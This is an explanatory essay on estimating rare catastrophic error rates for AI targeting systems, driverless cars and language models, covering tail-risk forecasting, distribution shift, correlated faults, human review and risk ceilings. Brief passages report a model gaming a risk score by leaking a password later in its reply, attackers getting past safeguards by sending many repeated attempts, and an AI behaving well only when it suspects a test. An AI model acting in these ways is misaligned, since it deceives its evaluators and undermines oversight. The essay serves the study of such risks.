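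The method assumes that deployment brings the same kinds of question as the test, only more of them, which would be a problem for the battery. The highest scores among friendly contacts might predict ordinary false alarms well, because those come from the same bell curve. But when a computer attaches another aircraft's data to a friendly jet, the jet's score can jump from ordinary to extreme. If this didn't happen during the trial, a forecast based on the top ten scores would not account for it.

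In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found this kind of underestimate in practice. They gave eleven language models real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

They change the model to make the forecast more accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small "test" part and a large "deployment" part, forecast the worst deployment risk scores from the test part, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. Training could also improve the forecast by making the model more dangerous. In a run without safeguards, the forecast improved, but the highest probability of a harmful response rose from about 11 percent to over 50 percent. The main method therefore blocks adjustments that would directly raise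 a risk score.

In one experiment, a model had instructions never to reveal a secret password. The most effective attacks made up 0.32 percent of the prompts, so a test set of 44 usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold and made the password far less likely to leak. In a second experiment, in which an agent crosses a grid with occasional traps, the squared forecast error fell 14-fold.

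The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the researchers tested them only on new examples of the kinds of task used in training. The training works because the large part of each split contains the rare attacks, so it doesn't protect against a kind of attack that nobody has collected. A model might also learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply, after the part that the score covers. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in about 8,000 longer replies from a larger model and found no leaks after training, compared with 388 before.

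### Estimating the risk without finding a failure

A more ambitious approach is to calculate the probability from the network's internal signals. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes describing, layer by layer, how these signals are distributed across the whole range of possible inputs. The distribution at the last layer then gives the probability of a catastrophic output, even if nobody has found an input that causes one. In the paper's illustration, a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active 1 percent of the time. If they are independent, the probability is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰.

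The independence assumption is also the weak point. The paper gives the example of a network that computes the same complicated yes-or-no answer twice and checks whether the two results agree. They always do, but a method that does not account for their shared origin treats them as two separate coin tosses and estimates a 50 percent chance of agreement. An error of this kind could make a nearly certain event look unlikely. If something in the battery's surroundings tended to activate all 20 features together, the true risk could be close to 1 percent.

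When the Alignment Research Center published the proposal, the method had not yet outperformed importance sampling. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested both approaches on small language models, using the output of a particular rare word as a simple stand-in for catastrophe. Importance sampling, which searches for inputs that trigger the word, worked better than extrapolating from the models' internal signals, and both beat random sampling.

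The ranking is less clear for the rarest outputs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. In this range, the search often found no triggering input and returned an estimate of zero, while the best earlier method based on internal signals tended to overestimate. The paper's new method breaks a rare event into more common steps, much as a one-in-a-million event can consist of six successive one-in-ten events. It was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. The earlier method could do better when underestimates counted as much worse, because its errors were usually overestimates.

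Someone approving a weapon should probably prefer a moderate overestimate to an estimate of zero. But these experiments used models with one to four layers, whereas commercial language models have dozens, and "catastrophe" is much harder to define than a rare word. For now, these methods can help developers choose where to test, but they can't replace a count of errors when deciding whether to approve a weapon.

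### When the field differs from the trial

Every estimate so far applies only to the conditions tested, so running the same trial for longer would not reveal errors that occur only in other conditions. Suppose the battery makes no errors in its trial, but 2 percent of friendly contacts in the field involve a situation that the trial left out, such as damaged jets returning at low altitude. If the battery misidentifies 1 in 10 of those contacts, its overall error rate is at least 1 in 500, which is worse than break-even.

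An Air Force experiment showed how far accuracy can drop when the data changes. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes a target-recognition program that had learned to find one surface-to-surface missile in a sensor's slanted view. When testers gave it data from another sensor that looked almost straight down on several missiles, it was right about 25 percent of the time. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the test publicly, was more worried that the program reported 90 percent confidence. A rule that sends only low-confidence cases to a human would have missed most of those errors.

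The 90 percent was the program's confidence, not an earlier test score, so the figures don't show accuracy falling from 90 to 25 percent. The 25 percent came from an experiment, although Air Force Times later described it as accuracy in "real conditions".

The Maven Smart System is closer to a fielded example. Air Force Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, reports that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time overall, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent. But these figures don't compare accuracy before release with accuracy in combat. Armed forces rarely publish both for the same system, so outsiders can't say how large the usual drop is.

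Waymo's human-driver benchmarks exclude freeways, and the company began offering freeway rides in California only in November 2025. A year later, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard" after several drove into a construction closure, Sataua reports. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo's record on surface streets is still good, but that record was little help in predicting how the cars would handle a closed freeway lane. New conditions like this are one reason to keep monitoring a system after its release.

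Tests of language models have the same weakness. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful test prompts with about 9,000 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Real attackers' prompts might look more like the test sets, but there is no large public collection of them to check. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) that what a model says it would do in a short imaginary scenario poorly predicts what it will do as an agent with tools, long streams of messy information and real choices. They call their evidence preliminary, but anyone using a questionnaire to estimate a failure rate would first have to show that the answers predict behaviour.

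### Failures that come in clusters

The rule of three requires independent trials, and contacts in a real trial often resemble one another. If the battery's 2,100 contacts come from 84 flights that each pass 25 times, the passes within a flight share a pilot, an aircraft and the weather. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of trials in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With m = 25 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the 2,100 contacts give about as much information as 618 independent ones. By the rule of three, a run with no errors then gives an upper bound on the error rate of about 1 in 200, instead of 1 in 700. Kaur uses the same correction but cautions that it is an approximation when the error is rare.

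Software can make the problem much worse because every copy has the same faults. Three Waymos entered the same closure on 5 November. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports that the company recalled 4,000 cars over 13 incidents in closed freeway construction zones. The 13 incidents may reflect only one or two faults, but every car with the same software could repeat them. For the battery, a wrong entry in the signature library could affect every jet of one type. If a trial includes only seven types of aircraft, 2,100 passes might amount to seven independent tests of the library.

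Dependence also undermines safety checks that rely on a second system. If two classifiers each confidently misclassify 1 friend in 1,000, and their errors are independent, both will misclassify the same friend in 1 case in a million. If a tenth of the first classifier's errors have a cause that also makes the second err, the joint error rate is 100 times higher, roughly 1 in 10,000. Butler and Finelli identify independence as the key assumption behind using separately written programs as backups for one another. Confirming independence directly would mean counting joint failures, which are even rarer than the failures of one program.

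### When someone is looking for the weakness

A random trial measures how often the error happens by chance, so it will underestimate the rate if an enemy learns the cause and triggers the error on purpose. If a certain pattern of radar interference makes the battery mistake friends for missiles, and the pattern occurs naturally once in 100,000 contacts, the measured error rate will be very low, but the actual rate will rise once the enemy starts transmitting the pattern.

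The rule of three also works in reverse, which helps an attacker who only guesses. If each attempt has a probability p of causing the failure, then 3/p independent attempts will cause it at least once with 95 percent probability. A chatbot that gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries probably won't give one to a user who asks a few times, but it probably will to a user whose program asks 30,000 times. Jones and colleagues also found that the risk from many attempts became high even though no single question was likely to succeed. Their forecasts cover attackers who keep using the same methods, and they leave attackers who adapt to the model for later work.

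The Alignment Research Center also considers that an advanced AI system might behave well whenever it suspects a test. A test without errors would then mainly be evidence of how well the system recognises tests. Such a system might occasionally mistake a test for real use, and estimating very small probabilities is partly meant to detect those mistakes.

### Wrong labels

Testers count a system's error as a success when the record they use to grade the trial contains the same error.

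On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials say at least 168 people died. According to Air Force Times, the building had once been inside a Revolutionary Guard naval compound, and people briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that the US military had set the coordinates using intelligence that predated the school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note identifying the target as a school. Former officials blamed the outdated records and the people responsible for them, not AI. If testers had used those records to grade a classifier, they would have marked it correct for labelling the school a military building.

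If the testers know roughly what share of errors they would notice, they can adjust for the ones they miss. Suppose investigators would recognise only half of the battery's confident errors. A trial of 2,100 contacts with no recognised errors then puts the rate of recognised errors below 1 in 700, but the true rate only below 1 in 350. If the contacts also come in groups of 25 with the modest correlation above, the upper limit on the true rate rises to about 1 in 100. To bring that limit back down to 1 in 700, the trial would need about 14,300 contacts with no recognised errors, or investigators who miss fewer errors and flights that have less in common.

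## Test whether human review catches the error

When a trial can't show that a system's error rate is low enough, the usual remedy is to let a person overrule the system. Many armed forces require human judgment over the use of force anyway. But Patriot crews could overrule their system in 2003 and still shot down friendly aircraft. Whoever approves a system therefore needs to know how often a reviewer will stop wrong shots and how often they will block correct ones.

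### What review is worth

Suppose a crew member checks every contact that the battery labels hostile before it fires. The reviewer stops a share c of the confident errors, so only the remaining 1 − c do any harm. The highest error rate the owners can tolerate is then

tolerable rate = gain per friendly contact ÷ (cost of an error × (1 − c))

Without review, the battery gains about 29 units per 1,000 friendly contacts, and each friend it shoots subtracts 20. A reviewer who catches half of the confident errors raises the tolerable rate of those errors from 1 in 700 contacts to 1 in 350. That only doubles the rate, and estimates of how often rare errors occur can easily be wrong by more than a factor of two.

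Reviewers also block some correct shots, which reduces the gain. The table gives the tolerable rate for several combinations.

| Confident errors caught | No correct shots blocked | 10% blocked | 25% blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 700 | 1 in 810 | 1 in 1,070 |
| 50% | 1 in 350 | 1 in 410 | 1 in 530 |
| 75% | 1 in 175 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 270 |
| 90% | 1 in 70 | 1 in 80 | 1 in 110 |

An excellent reviewer makes a big difference, but one who catches nothing and sometimes blocks a correct shot is worse than no reviewer. The table assumes that the reviewer lets all the ordinary false alarms through. On that assumption, the tolerable rate is 1 in 530 with a reviewer who catches half of the confident errors and blocks a quarter of the correct shots. If the same reviewer also stopped half of the ordinary false alarms, the rate would be 1 in 410.

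Human review can also lose about as much value as it saves. If the battery makes confident errors on 1 friend in 1,000, a reviewer who catches half of them saves 10 units per 1,000 friends. But the reviewer loses almost 10 units by also blocking a quarter of the 39.5 hits.

Reviewers are sometimes right to agree with the machine. At that error rate, the battery labels about 41 contacts hostile, of which about 1.5 are friends. Its label is right 96 percent of the time, just above the 95 percent that a cost ratio of 20 requires, so a reviewer with no other information should let the battery fire. But any clue that is even 1.3 times as likely to come from a friend as from an enemy should be enough reason to hold fire.

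In the quieter sector, with 10 hostiles and the same threshold, a hostile label is right only 72 percent of the time. The reviewer there should hold fire unless they have separate evidence that is at least eight times as likely to come from an enemy as from a friend.

### Over-reliance and under-use

People can go wrong with an aid by following it when it is wrong (over-reliance, or "misuse" in the research literature) or by rejecting it when it is right (under-use, or "disuse"). Dzindolet and colleagues measured both in *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (2001). They showed 91 college students 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and asked whether each slide contained a camouflaged soldier. The students worked with or without an automated aid that was right about 90, 75 or 60 percent of the time. Over-reliance was more common than under-use (.27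 compared with .13) at every level of reliability, including 60 percent, which is not much better than chance.

If those figures carried over to the battery, and a reviewer let through 27 percent of confident errors and blocked 13 percent of correct shots, the tolerable rate would rise from 1 in 700 to about 1 in 230, a useful improvement. But the students were looking for hidden soldiers, whereas the battery's reviewer would have to tell friends from enemies. Even the best aid was also wrong on about one slide in ten, so the students had plenty of reasons to doubt it.

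Reviewers may be less careful when the machine is nearly always right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people make more over-reliance errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. This lapse in care could cancel out an improvement in the machine. If engineers halve the battery's confident errors, but the reviewer's catch rate drops from 75 to 50 percent as a result, just as many errors get through as before.

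People can also cause a catastrophe by rejecting a system's correct output. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a passenger jet. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as an airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, replaced that identification with their own wrong judgment.

### How a threshold reveals reliance

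In one infantry version of identification friend or foe (IFF), the soldier's device sends a signal to the target and shows a light if the target's transponder replies. Without a reply, the target remains unknown. How suspicious the soldier should be of an unknown target depends on how many friends the system fails to confirm.

For example, suppose a soldier meets 100 friends and 100 enemies, can tell them apart by eye with a sensitivity (d′) of 2, and both errors are equally bad. Without an aid, the best threshold is midway between the two bell curves. If an aid confirms 80 of the friends, the 120 unknown targets include 100 enemies and 20 friends. Under the threshold formula, the best threshold for these targets is lower by ln(100 ÷ 20) ÷ 2, or about 0.8 standard deviations.

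| Threshold for unknown targets | Enemies missed | Friends shot | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 16 | 3 | 19 |
| Lowered by 0.4 | 8 | 5.5 | 13.5 |
| Lowered by 0.8 (best) | 3.5 | 8.5 | 12 |

Researchers can work out a person's threshold from their hits and false alarms. Someone who doesn't move it at all is ignoring the information in the absence of an alert from the aid, while lowering it by much more than 0.8 means relying on the aid too heavily.

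Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) used this method in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*. Their 24 participants did a simulated identification task with an aid whose reliability varied. The researchers told half of them how reliable it was, and this half adjusted their thresholds more appropriately than those who had to work it out themselves. In *Beyond Identity*, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) studied ways to show the aid's reliability on the display itself. This could help because a figure given in a briefing goes out of date when the mix of friends and enemies changes.

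Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson (2017), in *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, gave 28 soldiers a detector that highlighted people in a virtual scene. The detector was more likely to highlight enemies in some conditions and friends in others, so the highlighting was a clue to identity. The soldiers adjusted their thresholds for judging someone an enemy in the right direction, but not far enough, as is usual in such experiments.

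In the table, moving the threshold halfway removes most of the avoidable errors (from 19 to 13.5, when the best possible is 12). People may stop there because experience gives them little reason to go further. They also have to guess the mix of friends and enemies from a few dozen targets, and a cautious guess will stay too close to an even split. A dislike of shooting friends doesn't explain the incomplete shift on its own. If people treat shooting a friend as a fixed number of times worse than missing an enemy, the best threshold rises equally with and without the aid, so the advised shift stays the same.

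Bryant and Smith (2009), in *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments*, looked for similar shifts when the evidence became less dependable. Thirty people played a soldier in a modified video game, shooting at enemies as figures walked past one at a time. Each block had ten friends and ten enemies, and the two sides differed in uniform, rifle, direction of movement and whether they paused. In most blocks, two figures on one side each had one feature of the other side, such as a friend in an enemy uniform.

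The players shot 15 to 25 percent of the friends, and this rate didn't change significantly between blocks, although the hit rate did. Bryant and Smith think players raised their thresholds when friends had a misleading feature, and lowered them slightly when enemies did. The evidence for this is weak because none of the thresholds differed significantly from the one in the first block, where every figure had the standard features.

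### When an aid that confirms friends stops working

An aid that identifies only friends can cause friendly fire when it fails, because soldiers may take the lack of a friend signal as a sign that the target is an enemy. Kogler's (2003) Virginia Tech thesis, *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, tested this with live ammunition. Twelve military police soldiers fired M16 rifles at pop-up targets. Each scenario had ten hostile and five friendly targets, which differed in camouflage pattern. The soldiers wore goggles that let through 75, 10 or 2 percent of the light, with 2 percent being close to dusk. A simulated identification aid on the rifle was right either 100 or 60 percent of the time.

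Both the aid's reliability and the darkness of the goggles affected how many friendly targets the soldiers shot, and the effect of each depended on the other. Neither had a significant effect on the number of enemies missed. Using the aid didn't slow the soldiers enough to matter in practice, which is encouraging because delay is a common objection to adding a check.

The result for missed enemies is less reassuring than it sounds. Twelve soldiers each faced ten hostile targets, for a total of 120 chances to miss. If the true miss rate rose from 10 to 15 percent, the soldiers would miss about 18 enemies instead of 12, and a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

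Two later experiments used the same video game as the study of uncertain cues. In *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, Bryant and Smith (2011) first gave 24 people a rifle-mounted aid that lit up for friends, a handheld map of friendly positions, or no aid. Both aids worked perfectly. Players shot fewer friends and more enemies with either aid than without one, and results for the two aids did not differ significantly.

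In the other experiment, 24 people used the map, but in two of the four rounds it showed where friends had been ten seconds earlier. The players shot significantly more friends in those rounds, while their hit rate stayed above 90 percent and didn't change significantly. A friend who has moved on may appear where the map shows nobody and be mistaken for an enemy. Exercises had treated a ten-second delay as a target for timely updates, but Bryant and Smith note that the systems of the time typically lagged by several minutes.

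Warning the players about the delay made no difference. Wang and colleagues had found that information about reliability helps, but players who know that a map is ten seconds old still don't know where the friends are now. They could have ignored the map and relied on what they could see, but the experiment had no unaided round, so it can't show whether they would have done better that way.

Bryant and Smith attribute the extra false alarms to a lower threshold, because sensitivity (d′) didn't change significantly. That explanation is doubtful. If hits stay at 95 percent while false alarms rise from 5 to 20 percent, for example, d′ falls from 3.3 to 2.5. A real drop in sensitivity may have been too small to detect with so few people. The cause matters because training might correct a low threshold, but only a faster data link would restore the missing information.

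### How the machine's usual mistakes affect the reviewer

Automation researchers distinguish compliance (acting when an aid raises an alarm) from reliance in a narrower sense (not acting when the aid is silent). Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, had 68 people monitor drones with a collision-warning aid that was prone either to false alarms or to misses. Earlier studies had left open whether people react differently to the two errors only because false alarms are more noticeable, so this study made both equally noticeable.

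Trust fell by similar amounts with both kinds of error, but people's behaviour differed. They complied with alarms more often when the aid was prone to misses, and relied on the absence of an alarm more often when it was prone to false alarms. Both responses are reasonable. For example, an aid that rarely raises an alarm is usually right when it does.

The battery's strict threshold makes it prone to misses, but its hostile labels are nearly always right, so the crew would probably learn to trust them. The threshold that best limits ordinary false alarms may therefore also make the crew less likely to question a confident error. Lowering it to keep the crew sceptical would be a poor solution, because they would have many more false alarms to catch.

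Distrust can also spread from one machine to another. In Jackson (2026), *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, participants monitored two drones at once. When one was unreliable, they trusted and used the other less, even though it worked perfectly. A crew might ignore a good warning because a neighbouring system has been giving bad ones, so testing the battery alone could overestimate how well its crew will use it.

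### Who reviews, and what they believe about the machine

Kahn and colleagues offer some evidence that training improves review. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was on their side from the shape of its wings and tail. An adviser, described as either an AI or a human analyst, then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

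The cadets changed their answers a little more than half as often as the public. They switched in 8.5 percent of cases when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when told it was still being tested. The public switched at almost the same rate in both conditions (11.7 and 11.4 percent). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to either group.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. But the cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 percent of the practice aircraft right, compared with 52 percent for the public, which is about what guessing would achieve. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, so the cadets' lower switching rate may reflect skill at recognising aircraft more than better-calibrated trust. The public also took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets.

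In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide, the public followed wrong AI advice in 9 percent of trials. Those trials include ones in which the advice was right, so people must have accepted more than 9 percent of the wrong advice.

The cadets' response to the testing labels was sensible, given what they knew, but the "extensively tested" advisers in this experiment were wrong just as often as the others. Telling a crew that a system has passed its trials therefore changes how they review it, and if the trials left out an important condition, the crew may trust the system too much when that condition arises.

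Experienced reviewers can also trust other people too much. Marchand, Maille and colleagues (2024), in *Confiance et biais d'automatisation*, asked 37 French student pilots and 37 operational pilots and navigators to choose targets in a simulated ground-attack mission. A human controller and an AI-equipped drone each supplied an image of a different place, with a stated reliability of 20, 50, 70 or 90 percent. Participants had five seconds to pick one, and each made 64 choices.

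| Stated reliability | Students who chose the human's image | Operational aircrew who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Human more reliable | 76% | 89% |
| Both equal | 60% | 71% |
| AI more reliable | 37% | 28% |

The percentages are average shares of choices. When the two advisers were equally reliable, the operational aircrew clearly preferred the human. The students' preference wasn't statistically significant, and neither was the difference between the groups. Choosing the human in that case didn't mean giving up any reliability. In the bottom row, however, the AI was more reliable, so participants who believed the stated figures should always have chosen it. The operational aircrew chose the human more than a quarter of the time.

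This result is evidence against the idea that people always defer to machines. It doesn't show whether these pilots would catch an error, because the researchers matched the images so that neither looked like the better answer.

### Testing the reviewer before approval

The battery's owners can't take a catch rate directly from these experiments. Two-thirds of Kogler's targets were hostile, as were half the figures in the study of uncertain cues. In the example, one contact in 11 is hostile, and in a real war the share can be far lower. People who expect an enemy every few seconds will probably shoot more readily than a crew that has watched friendly aircraft all day.

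The aids in several experiments were also wrong far more often than any system that someone would consider approving. If frequent errors keep people alert, these studies overestimate how many rare errors a crew would catch. But real crews have more training and far more at stake than most volunteers, so they could do better.

Instructions also affect the results. Volunteers in the Canadian researchers' pilot studies worried so much about shooting friends that they hardly fired enough for the studies' purpose. For the experiments on friendly-position maps, Bryant and Smith therefore told players that the enemy was on its way to attack an orphanage. The false-alarm rates partly reflect that story, and a real crew's rate would partly depend on its last briefing.

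A better test would have the intended crews use their own equipment on realistic work with known errors inserted. If reviewers caught all 30 planted errors, the rule of three would put their miss rate below about 10 percent, provided the errors were independent. If they caught 15, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 31 to 69 percent. If they also blocked no correct shots, the tolerable machine error rate would then be between 1 in 480 and 1 in 220.

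The planted errors should be rare, or the crew will start looking for them. If the machine confidently labels 1 in 1,000 friendly contacts as hostile, only about one hostile label in 41 is a confident error. Matching that proportion with 30 planted errors would take roughly 1,200 hostile labels. That is a lot of work for a crew, but far less than waiting for 30 errors to occur naturally among 30,000 friendly contacts. The correct labels in the same test would show how many good shots the reviewers block.

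The errors also need to come from realistic faults and appear on the reviewer's screen as they would in the field. In the harder rounds of the West Point experiment, the researchers completely hid one of the aircraft's three distinguishing features, so participants couldn't verify the advice however carefully they looked. A battery's crew would be in the same position if a fault attached a missile's speed and altitude to a friendly jet and their display showed only that data. More time with the same display wouldn't help them, because they would need a separate source, such as a radio call to the pilot or another unit's radar, and enough time to use it.

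## Decide how much extra weight the worst outcomes get

The break-even formula gives large disasters no extra weight, although many people think losing 100 lives at once is worse than losing them one at a time.

### Two systems with the same expected deaths

Suppose system A kills one person in 1 mission of 100, and system B kills 100 people in 1 mission of 10,000. Each kills 0.01 people per mission on average, or about 10,000 over a million missions.

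Someone who uses plain expected value has no preference between them. The main argument for this rule is that departing from it leads to more deaths. If people disliked large disasters enough to choose system A even when it killed someone in 1 mission of 50, about 20,000 people would die over those million missions instead of 10,000. The argument against the rule is that losing 100 people at once can do harm that 100 separate deaths don't, and a count of deaths leaves that harm out.

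Conditional value at risk gives the worst cases more weight by averaging the loss over only a chosen worst share of cases. For the worst 1 percent of 10,000 typical missions, it is the average number of deaths in the 100 deadliest missions. Suppose that with system A, each of those 100 missions has one death, while with system B, one mission has 100 deaths and the other 99 have none. Both averages are 1. Over the worst 0.1 percent, which is 10 missions, A's average is still 1 but B's is 10.

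| Worst share of missions | Average deaths, system A | Average deaths, system B |
|---|---|---|
| All missions | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 100 |

The systems tie at any share of 1 percent or more, and system B is worse at any smaller share, so whoever chooses the share determines whether system B ranks as tied or worse.

The comparison also depends on whether the worst 1 percent is measured over missions or campaigns. Over a campaign of 10,000 missions, both systems kill about 100 people on average. System A's deaths are spread fairly evenly, so its worst 1 percent of campaigns average only about 130 deaths. System B kills nobody in more than a third of campaigns, but its worst 1 percent average about 440. The two systems therefore no longer tie, even though the percentile is the same. A government has to deal with the result of a whole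 campaign, so the campaign is probably the better unit.

The exact definition needs some care. As Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, explain, conditional value at risk is not always the average of the losses above a cutoff. The cutoff itself is the value at risk, an older measure common in banking and engineering. For the worst 0.1 percent of system B's missions, the cutoff is zero deaths, because 99.99 percent of missions kill nobody. The only losses above it are disasters with 100 deaths, but the worst ten missions in 10,000 include just one of those. The general formula allows for this:

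conditional value at risk = w × cutoff + (1 − w) × average loss above the cutoff

Here w is the share of the chosen tail that lies exactly at the cutoff. For system B, w is 0.9, which gives 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.

Value at risk alone would be a bad guide. At the same percentile, it is 1 for system A and 0 for system B, so system B looks safer and would still look safer if its disasters killed 10,000 people. Conditional value at risk accounts for the size of the disaster, which is the best argument for using it.

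The weakness of conditional value at risk is that someone has to estimate how likely and how large the worst losses are. Sarykalin and colleagues warn that it can perform worse than value at risk when the model of those losses is poor. System B has about a 90 percent chance of completing a 1,000-mission trial without a disaster. If it does, its measured conditional value at risk would be zero at every percentile, while system A would probably have killed about ten people.

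### A ceiling that no benefit can buy off

Another rule is to set a maximum probability for severe harm and reject any system that exceeds it, however useful the system is. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose this for systems built on language models, such as customer-service agents and clinical assistants. RADE stands for risk-adjusted deployment efficiency. The method puts a price on failures such as a mistaken refund and subtracts their expected cost:

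net value = value of correct work − (computing + retries + human review + expected cost of priced failures)

This sum excludes severe clinical errors and leaks of sensitive personal data. Abbas and colleagues describe a severe harm as "a budget to respect, not a cost to trade". Each kind of severe failure has its own probability budget, and the operator picks the system with the highest net value among those that stay within every budget.

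This spares officials from putting a price on a death, and it stops a large commercial or military benefit from outweighing one. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, add that a limit fixed in advance makes it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk the system turned out to have is acceptable. They also warn that it gives companies a reason to produce low estimates.

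A ceiling on the rate of severe failures has odd effects. Suppose it is 1 in 10,000 uses. One system fails severely once in 11,000 uses and another once in a million. Both qualify, and the operator picks the first if it is a cent cheaper per use, because the comparison of costs and benefits leaves out severe harm. Including that harm would solve the problem, but the operator would then have to put a price on it, which the ceiling was supposed to avoid. The ceiling also rules out a system that fails severely once in 9,000 uses, even if it would save thousands of lives.

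A ceiling of 1 in 100,000 missions on accidents that kill ten or more people would exclude system B. System A would pass because none of its accidents is that large, even though it could go on killing someone every 100 missions. A ceiling set per mission also allows ten times as many disasters when people use the system ten times as much.

Owners can quietly loosen a ceiling by dividing the risk into more categories. If each of ten kinds of failure has a limit of 1 in 10,000, the total can reach about 1 in 1,000. A single limit on the combined risk avoids this. According to Koessler and colleagues, US rocket-launch regulators once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast, then replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million, close to their sum.

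### Limits that tighten as the death toll rises

Regulators of industrial hazards often use a sliding limit, which permits large accidents less often than small ones. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, an engineering textbook, gives the usual form:

frequency of accidents with n or more deaths ≤ C ÷ n^α

The constant C sets how strict the limit is overall, and α sets how quickly it tightens as the death toll rises. With α = 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times as rare, which is risk-neutral. With α = 2, it has to be 100 times as rare. If C is 0.01 per mission, system A is exactly at the limit. System B is also at the limit when α is 1. When α is 2, accidents that kill 100 people may happen only once in a million missions, and system B has them 100 times as often as that.

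In the earlier battery example, suppose a friendly jet carries two people and an airliner carries 200, and the limit for shooting down jets is the break-even rate of 1 in 700 friendly contacts. The matching limit for airliners is 1 in 70,000 with α = 1 and 1 in 7 million with α = 2. By the rule of three, showing that the battery meets these limits would take 210,000 or 21 million contacts, respectively, without shooting down an airliner. Neither trial is realistic, so the owners would need some other way to keep airliners safe.

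A sliding limit lets regulators treat a chemical explosion differently from 1,000 separate road deaths. Many people want this, but views differ widely on where to set the limit. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. The UK limit for transporting dangerous substances is at the lenient end, and the Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels is at the strict end. Some of that 100,000-fold gap may arise because the limits cover different amounts of activity.

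Regulators haven't always enforced the principle, either. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) accepts in *COMAH Safety Reports* that judgments about safety measures should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go". But HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* describes a policy of not enforcing risk reductions when that is the only concern, and leaves operators to make cheap improvements voluntarily.

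Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, object that such limits are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. Suppose C = 0.01 and α = 1. A system exactly at the limit for every death toll from 1 to 100 would pass, with about 0.052 expected deaths per mission. A system that kills 100 people in 1 mission of 9,000, and otherwise nobody, would fail, although its expected deaths per mission are about 0.011, a little over a fifth as many.

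Evans and Verlander prefer to minimise average harm. This still allows extra weight for disasters, since someone could count 100 deaths at once as equal to 200 separate deaths. But the judgement then depends on the whole weighted sum, so one point above a line isn't enough to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

### Why a disaster might deserve extra weight

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, argues that armed forces should consider the damage that all weapons of one type could do if they failed together, since identical copies share their flaws. Human errors vary more, and Scharre thinks it very unlikely that thousands of soldiers would all make the same mistake at once.

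Systems A and B could differ in this way. Suppose a force has 100 batteries, and each shoots down a friendly single-seat jet on 1 day in 10,000. If the batteries fail independently, the force loses a jet on about 1 day in 100, as with system A. If they share a fault with a common trigger, the force loses 100 jets on 1 day in 10,000, as with system B.

This assumes that nobody intervenes. If operators could stop all the batteries after losing five jets, the shared fault would cause, on average, only a twentieth as many losses as the independent faults. Engineers could then correct that fault in every copy instead of having to find many separate ones. A shared fault is therefore much more dangerous when it acts faster than people can respond.

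Scharre illustrates this with two weapons that attack radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that someone has chosen. The Harpy, a drone that crashes into its target, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, and its operators may be unable to recall it. If both had the same faulty seeker, the Harpy would have far more opportunity to find a wrong target. A drone with several missiles could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

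Human variety gives only partial protection, because people also share orders and information. Near Saint-Lô in 1944, successive waves of American bombers aimed at the same drifting smoke.

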